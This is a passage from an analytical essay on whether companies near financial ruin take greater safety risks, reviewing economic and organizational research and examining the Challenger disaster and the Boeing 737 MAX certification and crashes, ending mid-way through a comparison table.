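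These are averages, and a few gamblers can do a lot of damage. Ben-David and colleagues mention a study of Icelandic banks that refinanced loans to their own owners as the financial crisis began. Chen and Duchin call the evidence on companies in general mixed. The studies they cite that did find gambling include one by Denes (2018) of distressed start-ups with venture funding. Such start-ups resemble the typical milestone-dependent company more closely than oil producers do.

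Gilje's result may not carry over to such companies for two reasons. Many of them raise money by selling shares, so they have no bank monitoring them. And an exploratory well that finds nothing costs investors money but doesn't hurt the neighbors. Companies may avoid risking their lenders' money, because lenders can punish them for it, and still endanger strangers. A company saving cash might even cut both exploration and safety inspections, which would reduce its financial risk and increase the danger to others.

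Evidence on harm to outsiders fits the gamble view better. In 2001, Texas began requiring oil and gas drillers to insure against damage they couldn't pay for themselves. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that small drillers' environmental record improved substantially. Their violations of water protection rules fell, while those of large drillers hardly changed, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Many small drillers produced less, and those with the worst records left the market. Some of them seem to have been profitable only because they could leave others to pay for the damage.

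This strongly supports Shavell's argument about assets, but it doesn't prove the drillers knew how dangerous they were. An insurance premium reflects the insurer's estimate of the risk, so it would also restrain a driller who thought spills were unlikely. Also, not all small drillers were about to run out of money.

Trout applied Shavell's argument to frontier AI by asking which companies would be unable to pay for an accident that did $20 billion of damage. Using figures from mid-2025, Trout judged inability to pay very unlikely for Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, but plausible for many start-ups. Those figures are now out of date. In 2026, for example, OpenAI arranged a $110 billion funding round, more than five times the damage in Trout's scenario. Trout expected the start-ups' finances to change quickly, and thought they would end up either far too poor to pay or easily able to.

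Trout also doubts that inability to pay is the main problem. In the standard model, people care only about the money they have now, and not about future profits or non-financial concerns. Trout guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident, but this is only an intuition. Including future profits doesn't remove the problem, since the $2 billion in the launch-or-wait example already contains them.

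### What managers have to lose

Managers often make the launch decision, and an accident may harm them in ways it doesn't harm shareholders, such as a ruined career, a prison sentence or lasting guilt. Suppose a manager in the example faces such a loss. If the company has a 30% chance of surviving the wait, the loss has to be about 6.2 times as large as the manager's reward for success before the manager prefers to wait. If the chance is 80%, it only has to be about 1.2 times as large. So fear of personal loss restrains managers much less when the company is close to failing.

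Feelings about causing an accident also restrain people less when they have large shareholdings. At a 30% chance of survival, an engineer who would earn $100,000 from a successful launch should want to wait if causing an accident would feel worse than losing about $620,000. For a founder who would earn $500 million, the threshold is $3.1 billion, so the two may agree completely about the danger and still disagree about whether to launch.

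Fear for their careers often makes managers cautious, because they can't spread their risks over many companies as investors can. Gilje mentions this as one possible reason companies near bankruptcy cut risk. But when a company will close unless it takes the gamble, the manager's job is at risk whether they gamble or wait. Fear for their career then gives the manager a reason to wait only if an accident would hurt their reputation more than a bankruptcy would.

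Shavell suggests that the threat of prison can deter people who have too little money to be deterred by a lawsuit. The threat probably works best when a prosecutor can prove what a manager knew, so managers have a reason to avoid asking for a written risk estimate, much as participants in the earlier experiments avoided learning what their choice would cost a stranger.

Conscience is harder to measure, but Bosch-Rosa, Gietl and Heinemann (2023) tested it in an experiment in *Risk-Taking under Limited Liability and Moral Hazard*. In each round, participants saw a grid of 400 red and blue dots for eight seconds, then decided how much of €8 to invest. The investment earned 75% if there were more red dots and failed if there were more blue dots. Participants had no time to count the dots, so they had to estimate the chance of success.

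In one version, investors bore the whole loss when an investment failed. In another, they bore only a quarter, and other participants bore the rest. Investors who could pass on their losses invested more, as the gamble view predicts. But when shown grids with the same number of red dots, they also gave higher estimates of the chance of success. The researchers attribute about a third of the extra investment to this optimism and the rest to the better terms. The amounts were small and nobody's job was at stake, so the proportions may be quite different in a real company.

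In a further version, investors were again protected from most of the loss, but nobody else had to bear it. They were no longer too optimistic, and they took less risk than when a failure would hurt someone. For any given estimate of the chance of success, people invested less if a failure would harm another participant, so their consciences did hold them back. But they also became more optimistic when they had something to feel guilty about, and this optimism increased their risk-taking by more than their consciences reduced it.

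## The view that a company with one chance has most reason to be careful

A company with only one product may not survive a serious accident. According to this view, that risk makes it more careful than a large company, which could drop the product and keep selling its others.

### Reputation as a restraint

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked why companies keep their promises about quality when no court can make them. In their model, managers care only about money, and customers can't check quality before they buy. But once a company cheats one customer, all the others hear about it and stop buying.

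Such a company keeps its promise if the future profits it would lose by cheating are worth more than the one-time gain. Suppose it earns $10 million a year more than it could by using its assets elsewhere. At an interest rate of 5%, earning that extra profit every year forever is worth $200 million today. If skipping some safety work would save $50 million once, the company does the work. If the extra profit were only $2 million a year, it would be worth $40 million today, and the company would skip the work.

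Even when customers are well informed, a company will always cheat if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of production, because it has no future profits to lose. To keep it honest, customers have to pay a premium, which Klein and Leffler liken to protection money. Spending that the company can't recover, for example on specialized machines or a well-known name, also helps, because the company loses the value of that spending if its customers leave.

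A start-up with one product seems to fit this argument well. It has spent most of its money on know-how and test data that may be worth little after a scandal. Most of its sales are also still to come, and Klein and Leffler point out that a company expecting growth needs a smaller premium to stay honest. A company that has 50 self-driving taxis and hopes to run 50,000 would gain little by skimping on safety with the first 50.

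Suppose a company has a 30% chance of reaching a milestone worth $2 billion, and an accident would end that chance. The chance is worth $600 million, so removing a 5% risk of an accident is worth $30 million to the company. If the necessary equipment costs $10 million, the company should buy it, provided it can spare the cash. The launch-or-wait example had a different result because safety there required time that the company didn't have. A dependent company should therefore be willing to pay for extra sensors, but reluctant to accept a delay that would last longer than its cash.

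Klein and Leffler also describe a case in which reputation fails completely. If everyone knows when a company will stop trading, no premium is high enough to ensure quality, because the company has no later sales to lose in the last period. Customers who foresee this won't pay for quality in that period, so the company has no reason to protect its name in the one before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Customers can still trust the company if nobody knows when it will stop trading.

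A short runway has a milder effect of the same kind. If a company has a chance *s* of surviving each year, and the interest rate is *r*, its future profits are worth

yearly profit × *s* / (1 + *r* − *s*).

For the company that earns $10 million a year and could save $50 million by skipping safety work, this gives:

| Chance of surviving each year | Value of future profits | Does it do the safety work? |
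|---|---|---|
| 100% | $200 million | Yes |
| 95% | $95 million | Yes |
| 80% | $32 million | No |
| 50% | $9 million | No |

A short runway thus weakens the restraint considerably, unless the prize for surviving is very large.

The model also doesn't show that a one-product company has more reason to be careful than a large one. Cheated customers stop buying all the company's products that they can't check for quality in advance, so a company with ten such products has more money to lose than a company with one. The one-product company will be more careful only if its managers fear closure more than they would fear an equal loss at a company that survived.

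### How much business an accident costs

Airlines defend themselves with a similar argument. In 2014, Tony Tyler, who headed the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, said that no airline would endanger its passengers, crew or aircraft to save fuel (Stamolampros, 2022, *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance*).

Tyler had an obvious interest in saying this, and airlines seem to lose little market value after crashes. Two of the studies Stamolampros reviews found average losses of 1% and 1.2%, and a third study found a loss of about 2.5% when the airline appeared to be at fault. These losses are much smaller than the cost to society. After a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in May 1979, airlines that flew the same type of aircraft gained market share, while its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, lost an estimated $200 million in market value.

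However, a large airline has many other flights to sell, so these figures are weak evidence about companies with one product. The losses were also smaller than those after drug recalls. Uber and General Motors each gave up a self-driving car program within three years of a serious accident, though the accidents were not the only reason.

### How managers react to the threat of ruin

There is some evidence that managers fear ruin more than the money at stake would justify. March and Shapira concluded in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987) that executives don't treat risk the way decision theorists assume. They care more about how large a loss could be than about how likely it is, so even a small chance of losing the company may weigh heavily with them.

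Laughhunn, Payne and Crum tested 224 managers from the United States, Canada and Europe in *Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns* (1980). When returns were below target but no loss would be ruinous, 71% of the managers preferred to take risks. The researchers then added the possibility of ruinous losses for 75 of them, and 64% of that group switched to avoiding risk. No real company was at stake, but the result suggests that managers treat ruin differently from an ordinary loss.

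A threat may also make an organization more rigid. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, argued from a review of earlier research that people under threat take in less information and their leaders take more control. The organization then relies on familiar methods, so it is less likely to try something new and risky.

Whether having only one chance makes a company's product safer depends on the company's habits. Engineers who have always investigated every failed test will probably keep doing so. A software company used to releasing early and fixing faults later may cling to that habit. If its leaders hear less from their engineers, they may also miss warnings that should have stopped a release.

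The theory is also vague about what counts as a threat. Amabile and Conti (1999) applied it to a company that was laying off staff, though such a company may be far from bankruptcy. DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than four decades of research in *Old Habits Die Hard* and concluded that researchers still need to clarify which threats cause rigidity and under what conditions. So the theory gives little reason to expect more caution at grade 3 than at grade 1.

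March and Shapira's 1992 model does distinguish between the two. Its managers focus either on their aspiration level, the performance target against which they judge success, or on the point at which the company would fail. Those focused on the target take more risk the further they fall behind it, because they want to close the gap. Those focused on survival take less risk the closer they get to failure, because they want to protect what is left.

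Managers tend to focus on whichever is closer, their target or failure. Suppose a company aims to have $100 million in reserve and fails when it has nothing. With $80 million, its managers take some risk to reach the target. With $60 million, they take more. With $20 million, they are much closer to failure than to the target, so they become cautious. Risk-taking rises and then falls as the company's position worsens.

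But managers can keep thinking about the target even when failure is close. Ross (2021), in *Aspirations or survival*, explains that risk-taking in this kind of model depends on people's resources and on whether they focus on the target or on failure. Two companies with the same cash may therefore behave differently. A chief executive who talks only about the next milestone may keep the staff focused on the target until the money runs out.

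Deadlines may also shift managers' attention. Lehman, Hahn and colleagues (2011), in *The Dynamics of the Performance–Risk Relationship Within a Performance Period*, argued that organizations that are behind think mainly about the target at first, and more about survival as the deadline approaches. Their argument was supported by 22,603 decisions in American football, in which a team on its fourth attempt to advance could kick the ball away or take the bigger risk of trying to keep it. Football is an imperfect comparison, though, because a losing team can play again the following week and a company that misses its only milestone may not get another chance.

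### Small and large shipbuilders

Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, used March and Shapira's model to study 11 listed Japanese shipbuilders between 1974 and 1995. They expected poor results to make small companies more cautious than large ones, because small companies have fewer resources to survive bad years. They measured risk-taking by how much the companies expanded their factories, which was risky because demand for ships fluctuated widely, shipyard machinery was hard to dispose of, and the companies guaranteed their workers lifetime employment.

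The small companies did become more cautious. Audia and Greve compared each company's return on equity with its own recent record. Their estimates imply that when the return was a further ten percentage points below that record, the smallest company (538 employees) had about 7% less machinery a year later than it would otherwise have had, while the largest, Mitsubishi (78,104 employees), had about 31% more. The effect changed direction at roughly 1,600 employees.

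By another measure, large companies showed no clear reaction to poor results. Companies of all sizes also seemed to ignore how their results compared with their rivals'. The difference between small and large companies remained after Audia and Greve allowed for cash flow, so small companies having less money to spend probably wasn't the only reason for it. Expansion also increased the debts of small companies but not large ones, so small companies had good reason to worry.

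However, only one of the 11 companies failed during the study, so it provides little evidence about the last months before a bankruptcy. Like Gilje's study of oil and gas companies, it measured financial risk rather than safety.

Other studies disagree about whether struggling companies take more risk. Audia and Greve found six earlier studies of companies below their targets. Four pointed to more risk-taking and two to less. One of the four, Miller and Chen's *Variable organizational risk preferences* (2004), found that poorly performing companies took more risk as they approached bankruptcy, the opposite of what fear of ruin should produce. In *Toward a Model of Risk in Declining Organizations* (1996), Wiseman and Bromiley found less risk-taking among companies with falling sales.

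Being small doesn't always make companies cautious either. *Variable risk preferences in new firm growth and survival* (Wennberg, Delmar and McKelvie, 2016) followed 14,760 new professional-services companies in Sweden, most of which started with fewer than two employees. Owners whose companies were in danger of failing were more likely to try to grow than to close and limit their losses.

These results may differ because playing safe keeps some companies alive but not others. A small Japanese shipbuilder that bought no new machinery could still earn money from repairs, a large part of the small yards' business. March and Shapira's model assumes that a company can miss its target without failing, which gives managers a safer position to fall back on. Managers have no such position at a company that will close if it misses its milestone. The same fear of ruin that makes a shipbuilder's managers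 hold back may therefore make a one-drug company's managers press on.

Some of the caution in these studies may also come from a lack of means. *Motivation and Ability* distinguishes between how much risk managers want to take and how much they can take, and proposes that they generally want to take more as their company falls further behind. A company with no money can't build a shipyard, even if its managers want to. But releasing an unfinished product may cost less than finishing it, so a lack of money wouldn't prevent that gamble.

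The best evidence for the caution view would be a company that postponed a launch for safety reasons while its money was running out. A delay alone wouldn't be enough, because a company may postpone a launch when its product doesn't work or a regulator hasn't approved it. If a self-driving truck can't yet handle heavy rain, its developer has both a commercial and a safety reason to wait. The company's records would have to show that managers could have launched, knew that waiting might put it out of business, and waited because of the danger.

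### Which harms fear of ruin can prevent

Fear of ruin can make a company careful only about harms that would ruin it. People have to notice the harm and trace it to the company before the deadline, while the company still has something to lose. A self-driving taxi hitting a pedestrian usually meets these conditions, since everyone can see whose car it was. But the pedestrian isn't a customer, so the company suffers only if passengers, investors or regulators react.

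The argument is weaker for harms that appear slowly. Suppose a drug causes cancer ten years after people take it, and its maker has a 70% chance of surviving each year. The company has only about a 3% chance of still existing when the cancers appear, so a scandal that would cost it $1 billion then is an expected loss of about $28 million today, even before interest. Cancer also has many other causes, so people may never notice that the drug was responsible. A larger company looking to buy the drug maker might check for such problems, but it could lower its offer only for those it found.

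When several companies contribute to a harm, people may not be able to tell which one caused it. Klein and Leffler note that one company's poor quality then reduces sales across the whole industry. Suppose ten equally large AI companies have models that help people commit fraud, and victims can't tell which model the criminals used. Each company could spend $20 million on safeguards that would save the industry $100 million in lost business. But the company that paid would get only $10 million of that, so none has a financial reason to do it. A careful company may also lose customers because its rivals are careless.

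Even if everyone can see who caused a harm, fear of ruin stops increasing with the size of the harm once it is large enough to destroy the company. As in the launch-or-wait example, the owners can't lose more than their stake. Managers may dread ruin more than the owners do, but they have no reason to dread a larger accident more than one just large enough to ruin the company, unless they also care about the people it would hurt.

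## The view that ordinary deadlines are enough, and the case of the Boeing 737 MAX

Organizations in no danger of closing also release unsafe products. If ordinary deadlines are enough to cause this, making companies financially secure would prevent few failures.

### The seals on the space shuttle

The best-known example is NASA's space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. The morning was unusually cold, and rubber seals called O-rings failed to close a joint in one of the booster rockets, so hot gas escaped.

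A presidential commission and the press blamed the Challenger disaster on NASA managers who, under schedule pressure, had overridden objections from engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters. The sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected this account in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). According to Psych Safety's summary of the book, Vaughan found that the managers had broken no rules and had not knowingly risked lives.

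The trouble with the O-rings began in the late 1970s, according to Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster*. When engineers first found a damaged seal after a flight, they tested it and thought they understood the cause, Vaughan told Retro Report. The next few launches went well, and then the damage came back. Each time, a second O-ring behind the first kept the gas in. NASA therefore waived its requirements for the seals and kept flying while engineers worked on the joint without much urgency. They also added a heat-resistant putty, which seemed to help, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

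Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept warning signs as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. In the later essay *System Effects*, Vaughan adds that the shuttle was still an experimental craft and that many of its parts showed anomalies on every mission. Damaged seals therefore didn't stand out at the time as they do in hindsight.

A run of safe flights is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose engineers think seal damage is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 4% chance of disaster on each flight. After ten safe flights with damaged seals, they should still see a 40% chance that the damage is dangerous, because a shuttle with dangerous seals would survive ten flights about two times in three.

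According to AHRQ PSNet's (2005) summary of the book, the other main cause Vaughan identified was that groups at NASA each held part of the relevant knowledge and tended to keep it to themselves. The engineers who warned about the cold before the last launch didn't have enough data to persuade the managers. By then NASA had accepted the seals as a known risk, so the burden of proof fell on the engineers.

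This account overlaps with the belief view. AHRQ PSNet also describes NASA staff explaining away unwelcome test results, as motivated reasoning would lead them to do. But normalization of deviance can occur even when nobody wants a particular answer, because a series of lucky flights is enough. NASA repeated the pattern with pieces of foam that broke off during launches, until foam damage destroyed the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. Two such accidents at a government agency are good evidence that an organization can misjudge a danger in this way without fearing bankruptcy. They don't show whether that fear would have made NASA's judgment worse.

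### One word short of the goal

The managers Vaughan studied believed what they said. But *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, 2004) reports an experiment in which an ordinary target led some people to lie.

In each of seven rounds, the researchers gave 154 students seven letters and one minute to make as many words as they could. They told one group to do their best. They gave a second group the goal of nine words per round, which only about one person in ten could reach. A third group had the same goal and could keep $2 for each round in which they met it. Afterwards the students checked their own work against a dictionary and reported anonymously whether they had made nine valid words. They did not know that each student's final set of letters was unique, which let the researchers match the reports to the work.

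Students who had made eight words were the most likely to overstate their results. Among them, 15% of reports from the group without a goal were false, compared with 34% from the group with a goal and 48% from the group that could also earn money. Students further from the goal mostly admitted falling short. Carelessness can't explain the pattern, because students with a goal overstated their results much more often than they understated them.

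The money made no significant difference, which fits the view that ordinary deadlines are enough. However, the groups were small, and $2 is far less than a livelihood. About 70% of the students who could earn money never overstated anything. The results suggest that developers may be more tempted to overstate test results when a product narrowly fails a safety test than when it fails badly, at least where nobody else checks the numbers.

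### Why Boeing built the MAX

The fullest public account of the Boeing 737 MAX is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, using an estimated 600,000 pages of records. Airline Weekly reported that Republicans on the committee called it partisan. The staff chose their quotations with hindsight, but many of the emails and test results in the report date from before either crash.

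In December 2010, the European manufacturer Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines that were expected to use up to 15% less fuel. The A320 competed with Boeing's 737 in the market for single-aisle aircraft. In January 2011, James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's commercial aircraft business, told employees that Boeing would probably not put new engines on the 737. He preferred to design a completely new aircraft that would be ready toward the end of the decade.

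That spring, the head of American Airlines called Boeing's chief executive. The airline had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade but was about to order hundreds from Airbus. Boeing gave up the new design. In July 2011, American announced an order for 260 aircraft from the A320 family, half of them neos, and said it would also buy 200 Boeing 737s, half of them with new engines. A month later, Boeing launched the re-engined 737 as the MAX. The industry analyst Richard Aboulafia estimated that the MAX would cost about $3 billion to develop, compared with about $10 billion for a new aircraft.

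The MAX would be cheaper for airlines if pilots of the previous 737 could switch to it without training in a flight simulator. Boeing made this a design objective of the program. In December 2011, it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required simulator training. By January 2017, Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and had options on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing between $200 million and almost $400 million.

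The objective influenced what Boeing put in the cockpit. In 2013, an engineer asked for a synthetic airspeed indicator, which computes a speed that can be compared with the measured one. Managers refused because of the cost and because the indicator might have led to simulator training. They were also short of time. The program's leaders kept a clock in their conference room that counted down to major deadlines, and in 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from testing the aircraft's electronics.

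### Software that relied on quick pilots

The MAX's engines were too large to fit in the old position under the 737's low wings, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. This made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, engineers added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS.

A sensor on the side of the aircraft measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. If the angle was too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots. If the sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight, and it could do so again after the pilots had brought the nose back up.

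The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing relied on the pilots as the backup, assuming they would recognize a false activation and counter it in time, although most of them didn't know MCAS existed. Boeing therefore didn't classify MCAS as critical to safety, a classification that would have attracted more attention from the FAA. In 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether the failure of a single sensor could set MCAS off, but Boeing didn't change the design.

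The original MCAS worked only at high speeds. In March 2016, two of the program's leaders approved a version that also worked at low speeds, because the MAX needed it to meet the FAA's rules on how an aircraft behaves near a stall. The new version could also move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of about 0.6. Boeing did not repeat its failure analysis.

FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond to a fault like this within four seconds, but in a simulator test in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing employees included this finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018.

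### What the FAA and the pilots didn't know

The House committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA, airlines or pilots about the ten-second test, although the rules didn't require Boeing to tell them. At least four of the Boeing employees who knew about the test were "authorized representatives", whom the FAA had asked to check the aircraft on its behalf while Boeing paid their salaries.

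Boeing employees planned some of the company's silence about MCAS. In June 2013, they agreed to describe it as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes, presenting it as new might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". In March 2016, Boeing approved the stronger version of MCAS and, on the same day, asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know that MCAS had changed. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

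Boeing also kept quiet about a broken warning. All MAX aircraft should have alerted pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but a software error disabled the alert on more than 80% of them. Boeing missed the error in a 2015 test and discovered it in August 2017. It postponed the fix until 2020, when it planned to launch a larger MAX, and kept delivering aircraft without telling the airlines. A manual it gave Lion Air, an Indonesian airline, in August 2018 described the alert as if it worked.

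In a 2016 Boeing survey of its authorized representatives, 39% of those who replied felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. At the FAA, 34% of the safety staff who replied to a draft survey from 2020 gave fear of retribution as one reason why employees don't report safety issues. The questions were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But the FAA sells nothing and can't go bankrupt, so fear of speaking up there is some evidence for the view that ordinary deadlines are enough.

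### The two crashes

On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air MAX took off for Jakarta with a newly fitted, faulty sensor. MCAS pushed the plane's nose down while the pilots struggled to hold it up. A third pilot, who happened to be traveling in the cockpit, realized what was wrong and told them to use two switches to cut power to the stabilizer. They landed safely, but the captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log.

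The next day, another crew flew the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. The crew on the earlier flight had saved the aircraft, as Boeing had assumed pilots could, but they had needed help from a third pilot. Lion Air may also have made mistakes. Indonesian investigators rejected a mechanic's photographs of the sensor repair because they showed a different aircraft.

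In early November, Boeing and the FAA each sent pilots safety advice that did not mention MCAS by name. Boeing described the system to airlines a few days later, after they asked about it. In December, the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the MAX fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. It still let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

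The estimate didn't mean that a crash was likely within months. If the fleet flew for 30 years, for example, 15 crashes would average one every two years, or about a 19% chance of at least one in any five months. The chance would be lower in the early years, when there were fewer aircraft. An official who expected a quick fix might have considered this acceptable. But the FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, told the committee's staff a year later that he wasn't familiar with the details of the estimate, so the clearest written warning in the case may not have reached everyone who needed it.

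In January 2019, Boeing wrote to the FAA that adding MCAS did not affect flight safety, and proposed that pilots should only have to read about it. The FAA replied on March 1 that this might not be enough. On March 10, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, which crashed six minutes after takeoff. All 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

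### Whether Boeing's survival was at stake

Boeing was not about to run out of money when it launched the MAX. It reported a profit of about $4 billion for 2011 and unfilled orders worth about $355 billion, roughly five years of sales. It could also have kept selling the previous 737 while it designed a new aircraft. Even American Airlines, which had just agreed to buy planes from Airbus, wanted 100 of the old model.

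The threat was arguably almost as serious as bankruptcy. The 737 was Boeing's best-selling jet, and an airline that retrains its pilots and mechanics for Airbus aircraft is unlikely to switch back soon. Boeing's other big project, the 787, had accumulated production losses of more than $26 billion by early 2015. The MAX became the fastest-selling aircraft in Boeing's history, with more than 3,600 orders by March 2017. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing earned $12–15 million on each one it delivered, so those orders alone might have been worth $43–54 billion in profit.

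That is an enormous sum, but Boeing could have managed without it. Between 2013 and 2019, it spent $60.5 billion on dividends and share buybacks, about six times the estimated cost of developing a new aircraft. A company that fears for its survival does not usually return so much cash to shareholders. When regulators later grounded the MAX, Boeing lost its most important product for more than a year and a half, and the crashes had cost it almost $19 billion by January 2020. It survived, even though the pandemic sharply reduced air travel during the same period.

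Permanently losing the narrow-body market to Airbus would have been worse for Boeing than a long grounding, because most customers waited for the MAX to return. But that loss would have taken many years, and Boeing could have developed another aircraft in that time. The threat therefore belongs at grade 1 (commercial pressure), though near the upper end. Avoiding simulator training mattered even less to Boeing's survival, since the discount for Southwest was worth only about 7–8% of the profit on each aircraft.

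### Knowledge and error in the records

Boeing employees could know they were keeping something from the FAA without knowing it was dangerous. The records include examples of people who knew about the concealment, people who knew about the danger, and people who knew about neither.

| Date | Event | What the people involved knew | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | Simulator test | A slow reaction to MCAS could be catastrophic | They knew of a danger |
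| June 2013 | Plan to describe MCAS as part of an older system | Calling it new could mean more scrutiny and training | They concealed it knowingly, but may have thought it safe |
| March 2016 | Approval of the stronger MCAS | The chief project engineer said he didn't know about the single sensor, the repeated activations or the simulator test | Information was divided |
| June 2016 | Emails after a test flight | MCAS could work against the pilot | They probably made a sincere error |
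| August 2017 | Discovery of the broken alert | New aircraft had an alert that didn't work | They kept quiet knowingly, but didn't consider the alert critical to safety |

The emails from June 2016 are the best evidence of an honest mistake. After MCAS had worked against the pilot on a test flight, an engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague did not think so, except that pilots could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", with the stabilizer far out of position. This was close to what happened in both crashes. The colleague was writing to another engineer, with no regulator or customer to impress, and apparently didn't see how serious the problem was.

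Mark Forkner, the 737's chief technical pilot, dealt with the FAA about pilot training, and his messages are more often quoted as evidence of guilt. In March 2017, he wrote that Boeing would confront any regulator who tried to require simulator training. That December, after persuading airlines not to ask for it, he boasted of saving the company "a sick amount of $$$$". He clearly knew what the training would cost Boeing, but neither message suggests that he thought the aircraft was unsafe without it.

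Another of Forkner's messages could support either interpretation. In November 2016, after seeing MCAS act at low speed in a simulator, he told a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that nobody had told them about the change. If so, the pilot responsible for explaining MCAS to the FAA had gone about eight months without learning that Boeing had made it more powerful. Prosecutors charged him with fraud in 2021, arguing that he kept the change from the FAA after learning of it. His lawyers said that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change and that he was a scapegoat. A jury in Texas acquitted him in March 2022, though the acquittal does not establish that he told the FAA everything he knew.

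### The criminal case against Boeing

Boeing never stood trial. In January 2021, the Justice Department agreed to defer prosecuting the company, as the University of Utah recounts. In the agreement, Boeing accepted responsibility and admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury later acquitted the only person charged over the deception.

In May 2024, the department found that Boeing had broken the agreement, according to ch-aviation. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy to commit fraud, but the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea in May 2025, after a change of government, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Under a new deal, Boeing promised to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for the families, and safety and quality measures, according to Fortune (2025). That is roughly what Boeing would earn on 73 to 92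 MAX aircraft.

Prosecutors argued that a jury might acquit Boeing, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported. Judge Reed O'Connor, who had said in 2023 that Boeing's crime might be the deadliest corporate crime in American history, disagreed that ending the case was in the public interest, but he dismissed it in November 2025. The victims' families appealed. In March 2026, an appeals court ruled that it had no power to overturn the deal and that prosecutors had consulted the families adequately (Chiem, 2026, *5th Circ. Backs Dismissal Of Boeing 737 Max Criminal Case*). The court declined to rehear the case in May 2026 (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*), so no jury has weighed the evidence of what the company as a whole knew.

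### How well the four views fit

The gamble view fits Boeing poorly as a company, because Boeing was rich enough to pay for an accident. Suppose that simulator training would have prevented the crashes and that requiring it would have cost Boeing $1 million on each of the 3,600 aircraft ordered, or $3.6 billion in all. Avoiding the training would have made financial sense only if the chance of losing $19 billion was below about 19%. If Southwest alone had received a discount, the chance would have had to be below about 2%. Yet the FAA's later estimate of 15 more crashes implied that a disaster was almost certain sooner or later. If Boeing's leaders made this calculation, they used far too low a probability.

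Individual managers had different incentives from Boeing, since none of them would have to pay the $19 billion. Boeing gave its chief project engineer restricted stock options after the MAX's first flight to thank him for keeping to the schedule. It also gave its technical pilots an award for their work on the shorter training. An individual could therefore have gained from a gamble that was bad for Boeing. But the House committee's findings include no message in which any of them privately predicted a crash.

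The belief view can explain why engineers discounted warnings that would have been expensive to act on. Boeing's letter of January 2019, which defended MCAS after 189 people had died, may also show denial, though a company facing lawsuits had legal reasons to write the same letter. The view fits the ten-second test less well, because engineers who wanted to forget an unwelcome result would be unlikely to have copied it into six documents. It seems more likely that everyone filed the result and nobody was responsible for acting on it.

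Fear of an accident evidently didn't make Boeing careful enough, but this is weak evidence against the caution view, which is about companies that might not survive one. Boeing's managers had reason to think the company would survive, because it had recovered after regulators grounded the 787 in 2013 over two battery incidents. Investigators found that flawed safety assumptions and weak FAA oversight had contributed to those incidents too.

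The routine view fits this case best. Crucial facts didn't reach the chief project engineer, the pilot who dealt with the FAA, or the officials who approved the manual. Vaughan found that people at NASA could follow the rules and still produce a disaster. Similarly, a draft FAA review in February 2019 concluded that Boeing had complied with the regulations during the MAX's certification. But some Boeing employees deliberately withheld information, which makes them more like the students who claimed a ninth word than like the managers Vaughan studied.

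The routine view does not explain as well why this happened to the MAX in particular. Airbus also put new engines on an old design in those years and competed for many of the same customers, but the A320neo had no comparable crashes. Larger engines were easier to fit on the A320 because it sits higher off the ground, and this may be the whole explanation. Still, almost every aircraft program has deadlines and targets, and very few lead to two crashes within five months.

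## Whether financially strained firms have more accidents

The Boeing records show how one company behaved under one kind of pressure. To find out whether financial strain makes accidents more common, researchers have to compare many companies, including those that had no accidents. The four views predict different results:

| View | Are internal risk estimates accurate? | Does more cash make the company safer? | When is risk highest? | Does the company hide information? |
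|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | No, they are too low | Yes, because staff can afford to face bad news | Near bankruptcy | Seldom on purpose, since insiders think the product is safe |
| Gamble | Yes | Yes, because the company can afford to wait and has more to lose | Near bankruptcy | Yes, on purpose |
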